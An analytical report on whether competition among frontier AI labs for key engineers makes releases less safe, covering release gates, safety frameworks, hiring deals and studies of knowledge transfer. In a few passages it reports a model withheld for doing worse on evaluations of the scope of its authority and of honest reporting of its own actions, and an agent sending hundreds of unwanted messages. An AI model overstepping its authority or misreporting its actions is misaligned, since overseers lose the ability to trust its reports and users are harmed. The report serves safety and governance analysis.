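# Competition for key engineers between frontier AI labs, and its effect on how safely products are released

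## The question, and the steps in the argument

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, compete for a small number of engineers as well as for customers and computing power. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that clears its users' inboxes and checks them in for flights. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that security experts considered the tool risky because it had access to private data, could communicate with the outside world and took in untrusted content. On 29 September OpenAI launched its own personal agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as a set of "always-on agents built to handle everything".

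A personal agent acts for a user across email, accounts and apps, often without asking each time, so its mistakes can do damage quickly. The two dates alone don't establish that a lab hired an engineer with careless habits, hurried to market and shipped something unsafe. The wider question is whether competition for key engineers makes labs less careful about testing and approving what they release. "Key engineers" here means researchers, engineers and open-source developers whose arrival or loss is likely to change what a lab can build, or how soon.

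### From training to release

In the first step, training, a lab fits a large neural network to a great deal of text and other data, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab's software rewards successful attempts. At this point, the lab's own managers are the people who can stop a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI describes the full version of this as an aspiration. In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, delayed the company's next frontier model by six weeks to work on its protections. He might extend the delay in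 January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run, to keep its burden low. If a lab leaves safety work until later, it has to do that work while trying to meet a launch date.

Next the lab's own staff use the model, often to write code or run experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether the model does what its developer intends). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that the company does before internal deployment. Managers can again stop the process, and outsiders may not know that this stage has begun.

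Release testing means the checks done before the public gets a model or product: tests for dangerous abilities, attacks by hired testers, and security review. A lab sets the rules for these checks in its safety framework, a written policy on which test results call for which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests of a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement, then send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak, but it cannot block a launch. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release and also appoints the group's members. The board may reverse the release decision.

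Outsiders have gained some access to this stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power since April to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Such access lets more people see the tests but does not by itself give them a veto.

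The lab writes up its tests and the risks it found in a system card, which Meta calls a Safety and Preparedness Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, calls for the company to publish these details when a model launches. Readers of a system card therefore cannot stop the launch it describes, because someone has already approved it by then.

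That approval is the main release gate. A release gate is any point at which a named person or body can stop a launch. OpenAI used this one on 28 September, the day before dots came out, when it declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase quoted at the top of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on the scope of its authority and the other on how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

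A lab can also release a model in stages, first to a few customers and later to everyone. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer over security concerns, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, only thirteen days after Stan's report. A lab can also decide to hold back a general release itself, as Anthropic did on 30 November when it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

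Most of these gates apply to models, and dots is a product. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* noted that it runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, so the launch did not have to wait for a new model. The Preparedness Framework calls for new reports on a product that uses an existing model if, for example, the product raises capability substantially or changes the conditions of use so much that the old reports no longer apply. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One OpenClaw user reported that the agent had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, a failure far below that threshold. OpenAI says it has other protections for smaller harms,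 but the best-documented gate was not built for these harms, which are the ones an engineer working on a personal agent is most likely to affect.

### Four claims, and three other routes

The argument that competition for engineers makes releases less safe consists of four claims.

1. A few engineers affect how fast a lab can build.
2. Hiring them changes the capability gap, which is the distance between the leading developer and the next one, or brings launch dates forward.
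3. A lab under pressure from rivals tests less or waives its release gates.
4. Less testing lets through harm that testing would have caught.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). People can therefore find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

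The direction of the effect is uncertain too. If a lab in second place hires a key engineer from the leader, the gap narrows and both may feel hurried. If the leader hires one from the second-place lab, the gap widens and the leader may have more room to test. Faster building also doesn't have to mean an earlier launch. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that the launch took place at the company's annual developer conference, and the date of a conference doesn't change because engineers finish early. If an engineer saves three weeks of building before a fixed date, the testers get three more weeks, provided that nobody fills the time with new features.

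Testing before release can catch some kinds of harm better than others. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Extra testing can therefore find more of those abilities before the public does. But OpenAI also holds that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence campaigns, better than testing before release. If so, a shorter testing period would matter less for those harms, and a weak monitoring team would matter more.

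Engineers can also affect safety in ways that don't involve a race. Colleagues may copy a new hire's working habits. An engineer used to publishing experimental code quickly may work just as quickly on a product with millions of users. One who has watched an agent misbehave in public may be more cautious than colleagues who haven't. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he wrote that an agent his mother could use would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

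Caution can also drive engineers away. Some join a lab to ship products, and if its release checks delay their work for months, they can move to a rival with fewer checks. A lab that fears losing them has a motive to loosen its rules even when no competing launch is near. Over time, the fastest builders might concentrate at the least careful labs, even if no lab loosened its rules.

Safety staff are the employees whose main work is testing, alignment, security or release policy. When they leave, the lab loses people who know how to run the tests and which results are worrying. A threat to leave may instead make a release safer, since a manager who expects resignations over a launch has a reason to delay it.

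### Measuring care and measuring harm

The evidence on these claims consists of process measures and outcome measures. Process measures record what a lab did, such as how many days it tested, which documents it published and whether it used its gates. Outcome measures record what happened afterwards, such as incidents, recalls and harm to people. A lab can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

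Suppose a lab's assistant has ten serious faults before each yearly launch, and each fault that survives testing has, independently, a 1 in 20 chance of causing an incident in the first three months. Last year the lab tested for thirty days and fixed eight faults. This year it tests for ten days and fixes five. The expected number of incidents rises from 0.1 to 0.25, but the chance of seeing no incident only falls from about 90 per cent to about 77 per cent. The hurried launch will therefore probably have a clean record, and nobody could tell from that record that the risk had more than doubled.

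Outcomes can also worsen when a lab is as careful as before, if ten times as many people use its product or give it access to their bank accounts. Safety frameworks exist to prevent the most severe harms, and a lab cannot wait for outcomes of that kind to accumulate, so most of the available evidence about them comes from process measures.

Those have faults too. Ten days of automated tests may cover more than thirty days of manual ones. OpenAI adopted what it calls "scalable evaluations" in 2025 partly because it was releasing models more often. A system card can be published on time but describe limited tests. Even a gate that a lab clearly used is hard to score. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the gate could stop a launch, but it is also evidence that the company came within weeks of releasing a model that did worse than the previous one on two safety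 evaluations. Gangwar described OpenAI that month as releasing models "at breakneck speed".

### Why before and after is a weak comparison

There are about half a dozen frontier labs, each with a handful of large launches. The obvious test, comparing a lab's releases before and after an important hire, therefore has very few cases, and one unusual launch can reverse the result.

Much else changed at OpenAI between February and September 2026. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Losing a testing team would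 make releases less careful and heavier monitoring would make them more careful, so any effect of Steinberger's arrival is hard to separate from the effects of these changes.

OpenAI also had a competitive reason to launch dots, which Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, described as an assistant meant to take on Meta's Muse. It might therefore have launched in September without Steinberger. It may well have hired him because it had already decided to build personal agents, which is roughly what its chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he announced the hire. In that case, the decision to compete led to both the hire and the launch, and neither needs to have caused the other.

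A researcher would normally deal with this by comparing the lab with a similar one that made no such hire, over the same months. Anthropic is the natural candidate, but it was changing its own rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It issued a substantially different version on 24 February 2026, nine days after the news of Steinberger's hire, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. A deeper problem with any such comparison is that if hiring by one lab puts pressure on the others, as the argument supposes, the hire affects them too, so none of them can show what would have happened without it.

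Models are meanwhile becoming more capable, which changes what counts as enough testing. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A lab could test such a model for twice as long as its predecessor and still leave more untested.

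Internal records of launch decisions would be stronger evidence than any comparison of dates. A launch plan rescheduled after a hire would be direct evidence on the second claim, and a message in which a manager cut a test to meet a launch date would be evidence on the third. Labs rarely publish such records, so much of the evidence has to come from hiring data, experiments, and older industries in which investigators gained access to internal files after an accident.

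## How the labs hire, buy and lose engineers

Hiring is easier to observe from outside a lab than launch decisions, which labs can keep private. Researchers announce their moves online and put their names on papers, and the larger deals attract reporters and regulators. Hiring data is therefore a good place to start examining the argument's first two claims, that a few engineers affect how fast a lab can build and that hiring them changes the capability gap. The data covers who went where, and often for how much, but includes far less about what people did once they arrived.

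Mealha (2026) writes in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that perhaps only a few hundred people can currently build frontier systems at scale. This is a journalist's estimate, not a count, but the labs have spent money as if it were roughly true.

### Four ways to get an engineer

The simplest way for a lab to gain an engineer is to offer them a job. It can also buy a start-up mainly to employ its staff, which is called an acquihire. In a licence-and-hire deal, the lab pays for the right to use a start-up's technology and hires its leaders, while the start-up continues with its remaining staff. A lab can also hire the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides what goes into the code, and leave the project outside the firm.

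| Deal | People | Code | Users and contracts | US merger review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hire | One person, sometimes followed by colleagues | Stays with the old employer | Stay with the old employer | Nothing to notify |
| Acquihire | Usually the whole team | Passes to the buyer | Pass to the buyer | Companies must notify most deals above a set value |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Founders and chosen staff | The start-up owns it and the large firm may use it | Stay with the start-up, if they stay at all | Usually no notification, though officials can investigate |
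| Hire of an open-source maintainer | The maintainer | Already public | Stay with the project | Nothing to notify |

A lab that hires an engineer in the ordinary way pays only the engineer's compensation. In 2025 Meta's offers reached $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The new employer gets the engineer's tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down, but has no right to the old employer's confidential files. Companies dispute where the line between the two falls. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires.

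Anthropic's purchase of Bun in December 2025 is close to an acquihire. Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is distributed as a Bun program. "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks," as Bun put it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025) reported that the price was undisclosed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house*, Bun had raised $26 million and had no revenue, but had enough money for four more years. Anthropic announced that the team would join the company and that Bun would remain open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code for free.

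Anthropic was already using Bun's code and could have continued without buying Bun. The acquisition gave it the team and control over what the team would do next. The team gained free use of Anthropic's models. In July 2026 Willison, a programmer who follows AI tools closely, wrote about how the team had rewritten Bun in another programming language with the help of many AI agents working in parallel. The work would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

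In a licence-and-hire deal in August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot start-up Character.AI, and the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, returned to Google, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026). A year later Google did much the same with Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant. For $2.4 billion it hired the chief executive, a co-founder and the research and development team, and got a non-exclusive licence, which left Windsurf free to license the same technology to others. Another start-up, Cognition AI, bought the rest of Windsurf that same month. These details come from a February 2026 letter in which three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged the antitrust authorities to investigate such deals. The letter also lists Microsoft's 2024 deal with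 Inflection AI, which cost about $650 million, and Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq.

Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025 was different because Meta bought shares. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. Scale's customers included Meta's rivals. Google, the largest of them, and many others cut ties because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor, so labs that had lost no engineers in the deal still had to replace a supplier. Within weeks of the deal, Scale had cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors.

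OpenAI hired Steinberger, the developer and maintainer of the open-source project OpenClaw, and has not published what the hire cost. Rivals could still copy OpenClaw's code when he joined, so OpenAI gained an exclusive claim only on his time.

### What merger review covers

In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits buying "any part of the stock" or "any part of the assets" of a company where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing most mergers above a certain value. That threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). Anthropic didn't publish what it paid for Bun, so outsiders can't tell whether that deal was large enough to need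 a notification.

A licence-and-hire deal can be worth billions and still fall outside the notification rule, because the large firm buys no stock and says it buys no assets. The Justice Department is now examining whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid notification. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Nvidia can answer that its licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that Groq's engineers are free to work elsewhere. Stanciuc points out that all of this could be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

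Under a federal regulation that the senators quoted, the authorities must disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and look at the substance of the deal. That purpose is hard to prove, because a company may have ordinary reasons to want a licence and some new staff. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has said that the agency can examine a talent deal even when nobody notified the agency of it, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). In June the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at spotting these deals before they closed, but he was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

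Merger review wouldn't tell the public much about safety even if it covered every one of these deals, because officials assess whether a deal reduces competition, not whether the buyer will test its next product for long enough. Protecting competition can also conflict with safety. If officials blocked licence-and-hire deals, more start-ups might survive as independent rivals. That would help keep prices down, but it could also make products less safe if labs cut their testing because they have too many rivals close behind them.

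Meador has raised another possibility, that firms hire talented people mainly to keep them away from rivals. That would matter for the second claim, because a lab that hires ten researchers and gives them little to do builds no faster, but its rivals may build more slowly.

### Counting arrivals and departures

Individual deals make news because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to the whole market. The broadest recent count comes from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the analysis in August. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The count included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and "members of technical staff", a title many labs use. It left out managers, executives, interns and people in customer-facing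 or non-technical jobs.

The main measure is the number of arrivals for each departure. At Google DeepMind this fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. For the whole of 2025, it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. DeepMind's 2 and Anthropic's 22 cover different periods, so the gap between the two labs may have been larger or smaller at any one time.

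The ratio also doesn't measure how well a lab keeps its staff. Two labs with 100 engineers each might both lose ten in a year. If the first hires 20 people and the second hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, although the second kept its engineers no better than the first. By Zeki's count, Anthropic's research and engineering staff have increased by about 152 per cent a year, against 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind. Much of Anthropic's high ratio must come from that growth.

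An earlier report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how many of the employees hired over the previous two years each company still had in mid-2025. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent, DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Although DeepMind kept its recent hires almost as well as Anthropic did, the same report found that engineers moving between the two favoured Anthropic by almost 11 to 1.

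Zeki found that of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months to August 2026, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI. The remaining 40 per cent went elsewhere, and Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that unusually many were starting companies and taking friends with them.

DeepMind seems to have gained specialists in large language models and related systems, although Zeki reported a net loss of this expertise. Zeki compared the specialists' share of the people leaving (19.2 per cent) with their share of those joining (15.6 per cent). But two people joined for each one who left, so every 100 departures would include about 19 specialists, and the corresponding 200 arrivals would include about 31.

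The second figure is that DeepMind has lost 13 of the 29 people named as authors on its 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If 78 per cent of staff stay for any given two years, which is a generous reading of SignalFire's figure, about 54 per cent stay for five (0.78 to the power of 2.5), so about 13 of the 29 would be expected to leave. The team's losses may therefore be fairly normal for the industry, although DeepMind presumably tried hard to keep a team whose work won a Nobel Prize.

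Zeki counts everyone equally, which is the largest limitation for this report. If a few hundred people can build frontier systems, they make up only a percent or two of the 20,900, and a lab could lose the most important of them with hardly any change in its ratio. Excluding managers and executives may also remove some of the best-known people from the count. Nolan notes that public information has gaps, and if one lab's employees update their online profiles sooner than another's, the comparison between those labs will be inaccurate. The published results also don't separate safety researchers from the rest.

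### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google despite spending heavily on its Llama models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this "laggard history" made some candidates hesitate. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg drew up a list of people he wanted to hire and visited some of them at home, occasionally bringing homemade soup. Meta offered large cash payments and compensated recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers.

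Meta hired several engineers from OpenAI, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models there. According to EMARKETER, it also hired Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini models, and Joel Pobar, who led work at Anthropic on inference (running models after training). It hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, an offer Apple declined to match. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, turned down a package from Meta that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, but joined the company a few months later.

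OpenAI's Sam Altman called the recruiting "distasteful", but his company also changed how it paid people. It awarded more shares than its competitors did, let new employees collect them sooner and gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Elon Musk's xAI hired more than a dozen of Meta's researchers and engineers, and several of Meta's expensive new recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

This wave of hiring mostly moved engineers from leading labs to Meta, which was trying to catch up. If those engineers were as valuable as Meta's pay implied, the gap should have narrowed. One version of the argument is that hiring puts more pressure on every lab by narrowing such gaps, and the later releases from Meta's new laboratory are one of the better tests of it.

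### The departures of 2026

Most of the largest moves of 2026 went the other way, to labs that were already ahead. The first came from Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had started with about $2 billion from investors. In January three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI together. Within a day or so there were reports of two more departures. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that some people were getting "insane packages" to go back. The researcher also suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to damage Murati's fundraising, since investors dislike losing founders. That is one person's guess at OpenAI's motive, but it resembles Meador's worry about hiring to weaken competitors.

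In July, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role had been hard on her health. Within days, according to The Information, she had arranged to return to OpenAI, where her subject would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

In June Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, less than two years after the Character.AI deal had brought him back. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within 48 hours, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent the next Monday. In August Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a Google employee for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. In October Google's head of data-centre design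 moved to Anthropic, according to *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) noted that one or two important hires help a lab recruit more people, while a prominent loss can encourage colleagues to leave. This makes any one engineer's effect hard to estimate, because part of their value is in the people who follow them.

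Kahn reports that when Shazeer and Jumper left, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs. Both men therefore moved from a lab that seemed to be slipping to one of the leaders. Their moves would tend to widen the gap. If a comfortable lead makes a lab more careful, the moves could have made releases at OpenAI and Anthropic slightly safer, but they may equally have made Google more anxious to catch up. The effect of Dean's start-up is harder to judge, because it takes people from Google without moving them to an existing rival, though a rival could later buy it.

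How long people stay also matters. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and left for Meta about seven months later, in August. He worked for three competing labs in a single year. Zoph, who had returned to OpenAI with him, had left by June.

Short stays weaken the second claim somewhat. A lab that gains an advantage from hiring an engineer may lose it within months if the engineer joins a competitor, bringing knowledge from that job and the one before it. Short stays also make it harder to link an engineer with a launch, because someone who shaped a product early may have left before anybody tested it.

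### What moves people, and what keeps them

Money is the obvious reason to move. Cash is certain, while shares in a private company are hard to sell but can become very valuable once the company lists on a stock exchange. In June 2026 Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a listing, and reporters expected OpenAI to list as well. Someone joining either company before its listing could hope for a gain that Google or Meta, which were already public, would struggle to match. Younger start-ups also offer shares, but with a longer wait and more risk.

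Some researchers also expect AI systems to take over more of the work of building AI, and think their own skills may never again be worth as much. This gives them good reason to take a large offer now.

Employees' shares could affect how careful a lab is, even without a race between labs. Staff whose wealth depends on a successful stock market listing may be reluctant to delay a promising product in the months before it, but they may also fear that a serious accident would ruin the listing. The hiring data can't show which concern matters more to the people who build and approve products.

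Many moves don't seem to be driven by pay alone. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper has said publicly why he left. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that money was the main reason and thought Jumper must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Researchers want computing power, and even a start-up with billions of dollars may have trouble getting enough chips because Nvidia gives priority to its biggest customers. Researchers also want a say in what they build. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

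DeepMind has also made it harder to publish. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products was among the hardest to publish. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. If the report is right, the policy directly affects safety because it discourages the researchers most interested in finding faults, some of whom can get a job elsewhere at any time.

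A lab's stated mission can attract people too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, reportedly because they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards, and Anthropic's reputation for caution has helped it recruit. In SignalFire's figures, it had the highest retention of the four labs, which suggests that careful labs don't have to lose their engineers to careless ones. But other factors may have helped Anthropic keep its engineers, since developers liked its models and its shares were rising in value. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that new people are now coming for the money.

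Labs usually keep engineers through vesting, in which an employee earns a grant of shares over several years. Someone with $40 million in shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $30 million by leaving after one year. A rival has to offer at least that much extra, which Meta was willing to do in 2025. Labs have since shortened these schedules to compete with cash offers, and Google has given some DeepMind researchers shares that vest early to keep them. Faster vesting makes a job more attractive, but employees lose less by quitting, so a lab that uses it may have to keep making new grants.

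A non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving, is a stronger restraint. DeepMind has reportedly held some AI researchers to clauses of six to twelve months, paying their normal salaries while they do no work. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce such clauses if they go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are based in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code makes most such clauses void.

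An engineer can therefore leave one Californian lab and start at another almost immediately, knowing what the first is building and when it hopes to launch. Trade-secret law forbids sharing confidential plans, but the engineer still remembers them. A researcher who spends a year at home under a London contract arrives with older knowledge, some of which will be of little use after a year of new models. Non-competes therefore probably slow the spread of know-how between labs, and they may ease the pressure on the leading lab because its rivals take longer to catch up. But they also harm the researcher, who may be leaving because of how the lab handles safety.

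## What a lab gains, and what habits arrive, with an engineer

An engineer who changes labs can't legally bring the old employer's files, so the new lab pays mostly for what the engineer knows and can do. The first claim in the argument is that a few such engineers affect how fast a lab can build. Nobody has published a direct measurement of this at a frontier lab. The nearest evidence comes from studies of inventors, medical researchers and start-up employees, and from AI researchers' accounts of their own work.

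### Tacit knowledge in model training

Much of what engineers know about training models is tacit. During a training run, for example, they watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss should fall steadily, but sometimes it jumps, and the engineers have to decide whether to wait for it to recover, go back to a saved copy of the model, or give up on the run. They can lose a good run by stopping too early, or waste weeks of computing by waiting too long. Engineers get better at this decision mainly through practice.

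Knowing which runs failed is just as useful. A paper about a new model usually describes the settings that worked and leaves out most of those the team tried and abandoned. Suppose a lab is choosing among ten designs, four of which look good in small tests but fail at full size, and each failure takes three weeks to show. A new hire who has already seen three of those four fail could save the lab up to nine weeks, even without bringing any code.

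Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, described this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recounted in Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). A researcher working at small scale can have an idea in the morning and see first results soon after. But an improvement to a small model may not carry over to a large one, and several improvements that work separately may not work together. The largest training run is in effect an experiment with a sample of one, so very able people have to look at the results and judge which parts helped. Shazeer has a stake in how highly such people are valued, but his point about sample size is sound. A lab can afford only a few runs of that size, so it can't replace judgement with more testing, and few people have worked on several of them.

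### What the mobility studies found

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, used patents to test whether engineers who moved from American firms to firms abroad took knowledge with them. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, so a firm that begins citing the patents of a new engineer's former employer has probably learnt something from the hire. The engineers built on their old firms' ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked there. More knowledge moved when the hiring firm depended less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. If AI labs are similar, a lab with little experience of a technique gains more from hiring an expert in it than a lab that already has ten, so hiring would help the labs that are behind more than the leaders.

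Patents cover only the knowledge that someone wrote down, and they take years to appear. Firms also don't hire at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work helped predict whether they moved. A firm that improves after hiring excellent people may have improved partly because it was already growing and could attract them.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, got round this problem by studying sudden deaths, which are unrelated to how well a scientist's colleagues are doing at the time. From 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the field, they identified 112 who had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. Using data on 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor, they compared the output of the dead scientists' coauthors with that of similar people whose eminent coauthors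 were still alive. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down.

Each star had about 47 coauthors in the data, so the loss beyond the star's own work was roughly the output of two to four average coauthors (47 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4, and 47 × 0.08 ≈ 3.8). Output fell more among coauthors who worked on subjects closely related to the star's. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency did no worse than the rest, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing the star's help with funding.

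A team whose output falls by 5 to 8 per cent needs about three to four and a half more weeks to finish what used to be a year's work. A few weeks can matter in a launch race, because OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra after roughly a month. The medical figures are only a rough guide to AI labs. A frontier lab may lose less, because it may have hundreds of people working on one model and can give a leaver's job to someone else the next day. But unlike a scientist who has died, an engineer who leaves may join a rival, so the effect on the gap between the two labs could be larger.

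Some knowledge also flows back to the lab the engineer left. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot* found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. Former colleagues presumably keep talking, which is easy when most of the big labs are in or near San Francisco. This would shorten any lead a lab gains by hiring.

A lab benefits from a hire only while the person stays, and staff who arrive through an acquisition often leave. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records to compare employees of acquired high-tech start-ups with similar regular hires made by the same buyers in the same year. According to Recruiting News Network, the sample covered 3,700 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*,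 reports that in one version of the research, 33 per cent of acquired workers left within the first year, against 12 per cent of comparable regular hires.

Kim's explanation is that regular hires choose their new employer, while most employees of a start-up have no say in who buys it. High earners, the people an acquihire is meant to obtain, left at a higher rate, probably because they had better offers elsewhere. A licence-and-hire deal may be better for the buyer, because the staff it chooses can refuse its offers. Pay has also changed since 2011, and a lab that offers tens of millions of dollars in shares can keep people who would otherwise have left. Even so, when Anthropic bought Bun, it couldn't assume that the whole team would still be there a year later.

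### The case against the first claim

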